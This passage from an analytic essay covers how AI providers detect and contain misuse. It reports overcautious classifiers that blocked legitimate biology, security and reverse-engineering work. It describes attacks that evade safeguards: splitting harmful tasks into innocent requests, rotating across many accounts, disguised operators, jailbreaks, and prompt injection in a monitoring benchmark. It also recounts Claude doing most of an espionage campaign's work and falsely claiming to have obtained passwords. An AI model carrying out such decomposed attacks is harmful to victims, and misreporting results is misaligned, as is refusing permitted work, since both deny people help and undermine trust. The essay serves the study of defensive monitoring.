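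The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why Anthropic found it hard to separate dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. Someone planning a weapon could describe his work in the same terms. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

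Anthropic then consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The 7 August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could ask Fable to interpret a laboratory result, discuss symptoms or explain a biology lesson with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

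The size of the drop shows how much the first version overblocked. If people's questions stayed roughly the same, about 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch were for requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer two months later. The company says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no figure for how often the classifier misses such research.

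This was a defensible way to launch, because most people lost nothing and those who did could still use a capable older model. It is much harder to defend as a permanent arrangement, because the people who lose the most are the doctors, biologists and security engineers whose work is the strongest reason to release such a model.

### Ten dangerous conversations in 100 million

Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. The following numbers are invented to show why.

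Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations, of which 10 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 10,000 is correct.

Suppose a second classifier checks only the flagged conversations. It catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first classifier's. About 8.6 dangerous conversations and 1,000 harmless ones remain flagged.

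| | Dangerous conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10 | About 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the first stage | 9.5 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 10,500 |
| Flagged by both stages | About 8.6 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 118 |

The second stage removes 99% of the false alarms but only 10% of the dangerous conversations. A small team could read the remaining conversations, though more than 99% of them would still come from innocent people.

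The figures in the last row hold only if the two stages make unrelated mistakes, and in practice they often won't. For example, both classifiers may flag a nurse's question about a lethal dose for the same reason. If the second stage wrongly flagged 30% of the first stage's false alarms instead of 1%, about 30,000 harmless conversations would still be flagged. If it repeated all of the first stage's mistakes, it would remove no false alarms.

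The stages can also miss the same attacks. The second stage only sees conversations that the first one flags, so it can't catch what the first one misses. Attackers also look for a disguise that gets past the whole system, and once they find one, the 95% and 90% figures no longer reflect their chances of getting caught.

Combining stages that work in different ways can stop more attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. A likely reason is that the probe uses the main model's internal calculations, while a separate classifier processes the text from scratch. The researchers measured agreement on attempted jailbreaks, so their result is only weak evidence about whether the two would wrongly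 flag the same harmless conversations.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the provider does next. If the system only sends the request to an older model, 100,000 mistakes in 100 million conversations may be acceptable. It would be indefensible to close 100,000 accounts, or report their owners to the police, to catch fewer than ten dangerous people.

An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. Suppose one million of the 100 million conversations concern security or biology, and all the false alarms fall on them. One in ten of those conversations would then be wrongly blocked, although the overall rate is one in a thousand. The real classifiers show signs of this unevenness. Sharma and colleagues saw refusals rise more on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and the probe in the 2026 system flagged more harmless scientific requests than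 a separate classifier did.

The published rates also measure different things. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch, while the 0.05% in the 2026 tests is a share of individual requests to a different model. A session can contain hundreds of requests, and it counts toward the session rate if even one is flagged.

### When attacker and defender ask the same thing

The arithmetic assumes that each conversation is either dangerous or harmless. In cybersecurity, the text alone often doesn't show which it is, because an engineer repairing a program and a criminal attacking it can both ask the model to find the program's flaws and get the same correct answer.

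In its explanation of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic divides requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block |
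| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic says that in high-risk work, the difference between legitimate and harmful use is who is doing the work and under what authority. A classifier that checks only the request can't establish either, because an intruder can claim to own a server just as its real owner can.

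Anthropic decides which security flaws Fable may look for based on how hard they are to find. If many available models can find a flaw, letting Fable find it too gives attackers little and helps defenders repair it. If only Fable can find it, an attacker could gain a great deal. Allowing some flaw-finding follows a long-held view among security specialists that finding flaws and reporting them responsibly does more good than harm. Anthropic blocks exploit-writing more strictly because attackers can build exploits from public reports of flaws.

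The rule is sensible, but it will be hard to apply with a classifier. When the engineer submits her code, nobody knows whether it contains an easy flaw, a very difficult one or none. An output classifier can look at the flaw the model found, but it also has to judge whether other models would have found it. The right answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. The rule also withholds the most difficult flaws from ordinary defenders, who are the least likely to find them on their own.

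Knowing more about the user would help more than rereading the request. Anthropic says it now uses "account trust signals" to reduce wrongful blocks, though it doesn't specify what they are. The verification programmes do this more thoroughly, by changing what the classifiers allow for people whose work the provider has checked. Both methods also make a stolen account more valuable.

### The cost of wrongful blocks

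Security researchers complained about Fable 5 as soon as it was released. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, saying that the model refused even to read a blog post if it was loosely related to cybersecurity. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking it to write secure code triggered the safeguards. Anthropic tells people who use Fable 5 and 5.1 for routine security work to "expect high fallback rates". A classifier built to stop the technique in Amazon's report blocked it in over 99% of cases, but for a time it also flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often.

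The complaints grew in the autumn, this time about reverse engineering, or working out how a finished product functions without seeing its original design or source code. A free tool called Reverse Engineer Anything had made this much easier with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, Koebler (2026) describes people using it to revive devices that manufacturers had abandoned, put new software on their televisions and turn baby monitors into AI assistants.

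By early November, many users were running into safeguards. Claude Code users reported that the agent refused to reverse-engineer programs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 stopped helping Jarred Walton, a former staff member, on 31 October while he was checking software he was developing himself. He continued with Opus 4.8. OpenAI went further and restricted or closed some users' accounts, including that of a user who had been working on Samsung televisions.

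A badly placed classifier boundary seems a likelier explanation for the blocks on reverse engineering than Koebler's argument that AI companies are protecting other large companies from customers who want control of the products they own. KIberblick points out that Anthropic lists searching for flaws in compiled programs among the tasks that Fable 5.2 blocks, and much reverse engineering looks like that. If Anthropic wanted to protect manufacturers, it would make little sense to let Opus 4.8 do the same work. Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote that his company's blocks were "mostly accidental" and that it was fixing them. Anthropic did instruct Claude Code not to copy specific video games, for intellectual property reasons, but Tom's Hardware treats that as separate from the security blocks.

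Nobody has published a count of wrongful blocks on reverse engineering. The evidence consists of individual reports, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* notes that nothing shows that removing advertisements from televisions caused the restrictions. The reports are still credible because they match the companies' documentation, in which Anthropic describes fallbacks for this sort of work as "expected routing" and OpenAI warns that legitimate activity can trigger a safeguard.

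Classifiers often block requests that the provider's rules permit. Anthropic's usage policy allows security research on systems that the user owns or operates, and a block doesn't necessarily mean that the user has broken a rule. A user who has broken no rule may lose access to the newest model only for an afternoon, but the harm is greater if the provider treats repeated flags as grounds for closing the account, as OpenAI seems to have done in some cases.

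Wrongful blocks can also weaken the provider's control. On 19 November, a software developer described asking Claude Code to look for simple flaws in his own project. According to KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), Claude found one he could fix with a single line, and the safeguards then stopped the work. He finished it with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the European Union. Matt Brown, a security consultant, used the same model to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. He suggested that overcautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in hardware and alternative models, according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot observe the work either man did with GLM 5.3.

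## Finding misuse across many requests and accounts

Classifiers that judge one exchange at a time can miss a harmful project that someone has split into ordinary-looking requests, especially if the requests come from several accounts. To find such projects, a provider has to examine many requests together, including requests from different accounts.

### Ordinary requests, harmful projects

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to build phishing pages and spyware to target people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into ordinary web-development tasks spread over later, smaller sessions. The operator used free accounts belonging to 16 one-person organisations.

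Some projects need no disguise because each step is ordinary. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to look up suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. These are routine tasks for anyone who buys equipment. But the manager also used Claude to write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. The requests for quotes look suspicious only to someone who has seen the briefings.

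In another case, a network of more than 20 dating apps had Claude play people looking for a partner, under instructions that looked like those of a legitimate role-play app. The apps' customers believed they were talking to humans and paid to keep chatting. According to Anthropic, neither the charges nor the deception was visible in any exchange, so even reading a complete conversation would not have revealed the misuse.

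Providers can therefore look for misuse in units of different sizes.

| Unit | What a provider can see in it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Request and answer | An openly harmful question | The purpose of an ordinary question |
| Conversation | Steps towards a harmful goal | Steps taken in other sessions |
| Account | Work that continues for weeks, or a plan mentioned only once | Work done from other accounts |
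| Cluster of linked accounts | One operator rotating among accounts, or many customers of one reseller | Work done with another company's models |

Examining many requests or accounts together takes more work and exposes more innocent people's conversations to review. It also requires the provider to still have the content. Some operations use several providers, so no single provider can see the whole operation. The dating network, for example, used Claude for its conversations and other companies' models for suggested replies and profile pictures.

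### Fifty accounts instead of one

A example with invented numbers shows how much an operator gains from using many accounts. Suppose a harmful task takes 100 requests, the classifier has a 2% chance of flagging each one, and the provider closes an account after a single flag. An operator using one account would then have about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of completing the task without being flagged.

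If the operator instead spreads the task over 50 accounts, with two requests each, each account has about a 4% chance of being flagged. The operator loses about two accounts on average and continues with the other 48. The classifier still has an 87% chance of flagging at least one request, but a flag now removes one account instead of ending the whole project.

If the provider knows that the 50 accounts belong together and closes them all at the first flag, the operator's chance of escape falls back to 13%. Partial knowledge helps too. If the provider can sort the accounts into five groups of ten, each group sends 20 requests and has a 33% chance of being flagged, so the operator loses about 17 accounts on average.

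In practice a provider can't close accounts after one flag, because classifiers also flag harmless requests. Suppose this one wrongly flags 0.1% of them.

| Rule | Chance of catching a harmful 100-request task run from one account | Chance of closing a harmless account that sends 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Close after one flag | 87% | 9.5% |
| Close after three flags | 32% | About 0.015% |

Waiting for three flags before closing an account protects almost all innocent users. But an account that sends only two requests can never collect three flags, so the operator with 50 accounts would lose none of them. A provider that is more cautious about closing accounts therefore depends more on identifying which accounts belong to the same operator.

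These calculations assume that flags are independent, which overstates the provider's chance of detecting misuse. Requests from one project tend to resemble each other, so a classifier that misses one may miss most of them.

Operators do rotate accounts like this. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh who used 29 accounts to produce fake political news. A program called "fake_news_3.py" requested the material in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Automation reduced the work involved, but it also made requests from every account follow the same patterns, which Anthropic has since used to build detection.

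### From a signal to a suspect

Anthropic's investigations start with leads from its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and publicly available information, according to its page *Threat Intelligence*. Investigators then review what the user was doing and how, and try to work out who is responsible.

Much of this work involves linking accounts. In one biology case, Anthropic found that someone had created an account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using the account. It traced the logins to proxies (intermediate servers that hide a user's location) shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. In a Chinese operation that monitored dissidents, investigators found a second group of accounts through shared infrastructure. Investigators can also link accounts by their content, for example when the same report template appears in accounts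 with no other connection.

Any of these links can be misleading. Thousands of strangers may use the same commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's network address. Several people may also share one account. The account in the biology case belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and only one of them wrote the grant application on poxviruses that concerned Anthropic. Links can also lead to people who have done nothing harmful on the service. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian team that was writing software for a swarm of attack drones, but eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work. A rule that closed every linked account automatically could easily shut out innocent colleagues, so a human needs to check the links.

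Human reviewers can't read everything, so they need a way to decide which accounts to look at first. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a score that Anthropic uses for this. It runs from 0 to 100 and adds up what is known about the user, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential damage. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero for one makes the whole score zero. With addition, someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still scores high enough to attract attention.

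Guru and colleagues scored the risk of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The attributes analysts usually rely on were poor guides to this score. The number of attack techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with it, and the user's technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. The strongest marker was lateral movement, or moving from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This result may be partly circular, since Anthropic's scoring gives such techniques a high weight.

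Providers often rely on operators' carelessness to identify who is behind misuse. The people running three Iranian propaganda operations hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but according to Anthropic they repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and roles. Conclusions are weaker when operators are more careful. For example, Anthropic has only "low confidence" that a contractor for Chinese state security ran an operation to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. A provider can close an account without knowing who is responsible, but knowing helps it recognise the same people when they return.

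### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known investigation of this kind. The company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people it has caught abusing AI.

The attackers built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. After a human operator chose a target, the framework divided the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences.

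They targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. At one technology company, the attackers had Claude search internal databases, extract data and sort it by its value to an intelligence service. They also appear to have handed their access to other teams after the first phase.

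Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter post about the case, Anthropic put the human contribution at perhaps four to six important decisions per target campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw and build an exploit, and the operator took two to ten minutes to review the result and approve the attack. But Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

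Anthropic detected the attackers in mid-September 2025 because of "the sustained nature of the attack". At its peak, the campaign produced thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the error a day later. Even the corrected rate is far beyond what a human hacker could manage, but plenty of legitimate software sends requests just as quickly, so speed alone would not have identified an attack.

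Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It banned accounts as it identified them, so some may have stayed active for part of that time. Anthropic has not published a start date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the attackers worked before it noticed them. They had at least several days, since Claude carried information over between sessions that far apart. The company concedes that the attackers' cover story worked long enough for them to launch the campaign.

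AI CERTs, a certification company, notes that some researchers urge caution about the case because of limited independent validation. Their caution is reasonable, since the report does not name the victims and includes no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other defenders could have used to look for the same attackers. The 80% to 90% figure rests on Anthropic's own analysis of request volumes and activity patterns, which outsiders can't repeat. Anthropic also stood to gain from a story that showed a capable model and vigilant investigators. But parts of the story reflect badly on the company, since its model did most of the attackers' work and some intrusions succeeded before anyone stopped them. The broad account is credible, but the percentages are one company's estimates. Anthropic has since become more open, and its September 2026 report includes indicators for many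 of its cases.

Guru and colleagues later gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although it had used only 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used. It stood out because the framework chained the techniques together with so little human help. A system that only counted suspicious techniques would not have ranked this account near the top.

### Signals of other kinds

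GTG-1002 generated a lot of conspicuous activity. Other operations have been discovered in quite different ways, sometimes through evidence from outside the conversations with the model.

On 11 September 2025, a group of news websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The sites claimed to be independent local newsrooms. Anthropic found about 70 of them, all hosted on shared infrastructure, and traced them to a single account. A French advertising agency was using Claude to rewrite real news with a political slant suited to each audience, and it published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Because rewriting a news story is a common and harmless request, the timing of publication was far stronger evidence of misuse than any prompt.

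Investigating one blocked request can also reveal a much larger group of users. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked every exchange in which someone sought help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application named a military research institute, and Anthropic investigated further. It found that the request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised its location and used a service with zero data retention (ZDR), which hid the content of its requests.

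OpenAI's evidence often includes an operation's internal paperwork. In October 2026 it banned a group of Russian accounts linked to a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating propaganda with it. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reports that the staff of a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men also used ChatGPT to write status reports, which listed the projected payout from each victim.

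Such documents show how an operation is organized, but they aren't reliable evidence that it worked. OpenAI could not verify the scammers' claims about their revenue. BusinessToday's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that internal documents also seemed to exaggerate the propaganda's success. To measure an operation's effects, a provider has to look outside its own service. In another of OpenAI's cases, investigators matched a batch of comments written by one ChatGPT account to posts from six accounts on X.

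Evidence of misuse sometimes comes from outside the provider, as when the LLMjacking victims in Google's report noticed their bills. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its September report from outside tips. Researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner pointed it to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI warned it about people who kept returning to ChatGPT after bans, which led Anthropic to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Cooperation between competitors is valuable because an operator who loses access to one company's model can open an account with another.

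### How early is early?

Companies often say they disrupted an operation early. The published cases allow only a rough check of that claim, because few give the date of the first misuse. Most of the durations below are therefore minimums. The last row is from OpenAI, as reported by BusinessToday, and the others are from Anthropic and its report on GTG-1002.

| Case | How long the misuse ran | What had happened by the time it ended |
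|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage | At least several days | A handful of successful intrusions |
| Hacktivist attacks on European political organisations | About a month | Access to the systems of at least 14 organisations |
| Data thieves using a victim's API key | About three weeks on that key | Further attacks, including the compromise of a French retail chain |
| Dating apps | At least two weeks | At least 25,000 people had talked to the AI personas |
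| False local newsrooms | Probably eleven weeks or more | Thousands of articles, with few real readers |
| Russian drone software | At most three and a half months | Code running on real hardware, but no known use in combat |
| Surveillance platform for Gulf customers | Not published | A pilot, with no known use of its later stages against real targets |
| Iranian articles under false names | Not published | Almost 100 articles published or syndicated |

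The figure for the newsrooms is inferred from two dates. The nearly identical articles appeared on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards. If both dates are right, the account stayed open for at least eleven weeks after the first visible sign, although Anthropic describes the disruption as early.

That description may still be fair, because what counts as early depends on how quickly the harm happens. False newsrooms need months to build an audience, and these had hardly any readers when Anthropic closed the account. A break-in can be over the day it starts. In one attack, the data thieves in the table, suspected affiliates of a group called ShinyHunters, used a single stolen credential to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so an investigator who read the alert the next morning would have been too late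 to stop them.

Misuse that involves writing software has to be caught before the user has a working product. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. Anthropic closed the account, but the system was already in place and ran on local models. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write rocket guidance software had already test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. By then it had also built simulation tools that would work without Claude.

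### Monitors that judge a sequence

Investigators work slowly, so researchers are trying to automate more of the job. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests software that reads a series of steps by an AI agent and judges whether they are harmful when taken together.

The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. Some contain decomposition attacks, in which the user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Others contain prompt injections, in which a compromised tool passes the agent a malicious instruction. The benchmark also includes harmless transcripts for comparison and transcripts in which the agent refuses. For each attack, the researchers marked a "harm window", which starts when the agent first commits to a harmful action and ends when it achieves the harmful goal.

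They tested 17 monitor configurations. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Monitors that focused on the agent's actions scored 0.95 on decomposition attacks and 0.99 on injections. Monitors that focused on content scored only 0.52 on injections, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

But a monitor can give the whole transcript a high score and still fail to identify where the harm began. When the researchers checked whether the monitors' first alarm fell inside the harm window, every monitor did poorly on decomposition attacks. This is a serious weakness for a provider that wants to interrupt an attack. An alarm after the window closes helps an investigator but comes too late to protect the victim, and an earlier one may be based on a harmless request.

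Even a monitor with an AUC of 0.95 can miss most misuse when misuse is rare and false alarms must therefore be kept low. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless sequences follow bell curves of the same width. If the provider sets the threshold so that the monitor wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless sequences, it would catch about 22% of the harmful ones, though real scores may be distributed differently. The benchmark also tests transcripts one at a time, so its results don't show how well a monitor would detect an operator who spreads the steps over 50 accounts.

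### The misses nobody counts

Every published case supports the third premise of the containment argument, that misuse leaves recognisable traces. This is almost inevitable, because companies can only report misuse they noticed.

For the same reason, threat reports can't provide a detection rate. Suppose a provider finds 800 malicious accounts in a year. That is 80% of them if there were 1,000 in total but only 1% if there were 80,000, and the published report would look the same either way. The number of cases can rise because attackers have become more active or because the provider has become better at detecting them. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

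The cases that companies find are unlikely to be typical of the ones they miss. GTG-1002 was unusually persistent, the Bangladeshi operator used the same format every time, and the Iranian propagandists named their own institutions. Someone who worked slowly, varied their habits and kept quiet about their purpose would be less likely to appear in a report. Reports then cover only some of the cases found. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to analyse.

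Anthropic learned about some operations from outsiders before its own systems had alerted it to them. It also acknowledges that in one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. These examples don't show how often monitoring misses misuse.

A provider could estimate its detection rate by hiring a team to run staged operations from ordinary-looking accounts, without telling its investigators, and counting how many the investigators find. If they found 30 out of 40, the estimated rate would be 75%, and the true rate for operations of that kind would probably lie between about 60% and 86%. The result would apply only to the methods the testers thought of, but it would still be much better evidence than a list of successful detections.

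Outside auditors could examine accounts that the provider had not flagged. A random sample would rarely work. If one account in 100,000 is malicious, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none, so auditors would have to focus on riskier groups. Anthropic did a similar search itself, covering 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. Such a search can find unflagged misuse, but only among accounts the provider has already linked to these institutions.

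Investigations that begin with the victims could also help. Police or security firms sometimes recover an attacker's files and learn which AI model the attacker used. If they kept a list of such cases, they could ask the provider how many it already knew about. If the provider had independently found 20 out of 40 cases, that would suggest a detection rate of about 50%, at least for attacks serious enough to attract the police. But the two lists would have to be independent, and the tips that companies and investigators rightly share make them less so. Investigations can also take months. By the time the police examine an attacker's laptop, the provider may have deleted the conversations and be able to check only whether it had flagged the account.

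## Acting on what is found, up to withdrawing a model

The fourth premise of the containment argument is that once a provider finds misuse, it acts in time to prevent most of the harm. How drastic its response should be depends on how sure it is of the misuse, how bad the harm could be, and how many innocent people the response would affect.

### From a warning to a recall

A warning barely inconveniences an innocent user and may be enough for someone who broke a rule through carelessness, but a determined attacker learns from it that the provider has noticed him. Throttling, or limiting how many requests an account can send in a given time, slows automated work while investigators look into it. It would have considerably slowed the GTG-1002 hackers, who sent several requests per second at their peak, but a person typing questions would hardly notice it.

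Closing an account stops misuse through that account, but the operator may have others. Closing the first account may alert the operator before the provider has found the rest, but waiting to find them lets the attack continue.

Other responses change the service for everyone. A provider can retrain a classifier to block a technique. It can also remove a capability, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Finally, it can withdraw the model.

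*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses several of these responses. It suspends an account temporarily after repeated suspicious requests. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account. A human reviews the worst cases and reports those users to the authorities. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, buys others on black markets when an amateur could afford them, and retrains the model and its classifiers every 24 hours to block the jailbreaks it has found.

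Open release rules out most of this.

| Response | Who is affected | What the developer can do once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | One user | Nothing, because it doesn't know who the users are |
| Throttling | One account | Nothing |
| Closing an account | One account holder | Nothing, beyond trying to enforce a licence |
| Retraining a classifier | All users | Publish the new classifier, which users can leave out |
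| Removing a capability | All users, or all unvetted ones | Publish a safer version, while the old one still works |
| Withdrawing the model | All users | Take down the download page, while existing copies still work |

### Turning effort and speed into a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues wrote a safety case to assess whether such responses make a model safe enough to offer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. They argue that safeguards rarely make misuse impossible but do slow it down, and that people who have to spend longer on a harmful project are more likely to give up.

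The developer first measures how much effort it takes to misuse the model. Experts write a set of requests that someone would need answered to cause a particular harm. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them, with its members paid large sums for succeeding, and the developer records how long each member takes. Repeatedly banning the testers would make the results erratic, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. A second team determines how much time to add by testing how hard it is to get a new account past the identity checks.

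The developer then uses these times in what the researchers call an uplift model. The expected harm in a year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how long people persist before giving up, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who has put in time *t*. Safeguards change only *p*. If a person makes *Q* useful requests a day, *r* requests take *r/Q* days on an unprotected model. On a protected one they take *r/Q + E(r)* days, where *E(r)* is the time spent getting past the safeguards, and the person is then as likely to succeed as before. The developer calculates the harm with the protected model and subtracts the harm that would occur without it.

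In a simplified example with invented numbers, there are 20 attempts a year, and each person who persists long enough to finish has a 10% chance of success.

| Situation | Days needed | Share of people who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model isn't available | 200 | 5% | 0.10 |
| Model without safeguards | 60 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Model with classifiers | 120 | 10% | 0.20 |
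| Model with classifiers and account bans | 150 | 7% | 0.14 |

The unprotected model adds 0.7 successes a year, the classifiers reduce that to 0.1, and bans reduce it to 0.04. Bans help here even though every banned person can eventually return, because getting each new account takes time.

The provider's speed matters when the safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which someone discovers a universal jailbreak, and the model then behaves as if it had no safeguards. The risk rises gradually because people still need time to complete their projects. With the researchers' example settings, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit. A developer that always repairs its safeguards or restricts access within one month would have acted in time.

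The researchers acknowledge that the one-month figure is arbitrary, and they call the whole calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Many of those inputs come from expert surveys. At least one, the effort needed to find a jailbreak, is now easier to measure. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the same search found universal jailbreaks on two leading models for under $300, but found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,000.

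A bigger limitation is that the safety case covers only novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt. It leaves out state hackers like GTG-1002, and it doesn't work for harms that take only a few requests or a few days. The data thieves who took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours would have finished before even a daily update reached them. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem. For slower attacks, their method helps a provider decide how quickly it must respond and shows that stronger safeguards can give it more time.

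### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most drastic response so far came from a government. Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable's safeguards. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that US officials learned of this through Amazon's chief executive. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that five other companies testing the model were also involved.

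What happened on Friday 12 June is disputed. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Another told Fox Business that the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said that Anthropic received no details in the first call, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that it never refused to fix a problem. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a company can refuse to take a product offline when given no explanation and still be willing to fix it.

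At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter placed both models under export controls, so Anthropic needed a licence to provide them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

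The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. That night it cut off everyone, Americans included. Its other models stayed available.

Software built on the API also lost access to the two models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm advised companies to look for internal tools, automated agents and sales platforms that might call the models without anyone noticing. If a foreign employee could reach a controlled model through such a tool, the company might be breaking the rules.

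### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic argued from the start that the finding was minor. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the flaws Fable found were simple and already known. In a fuller account published on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

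The company then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. If this is right, attackers who lost access to Fable could still use other models to do everything described in the report.

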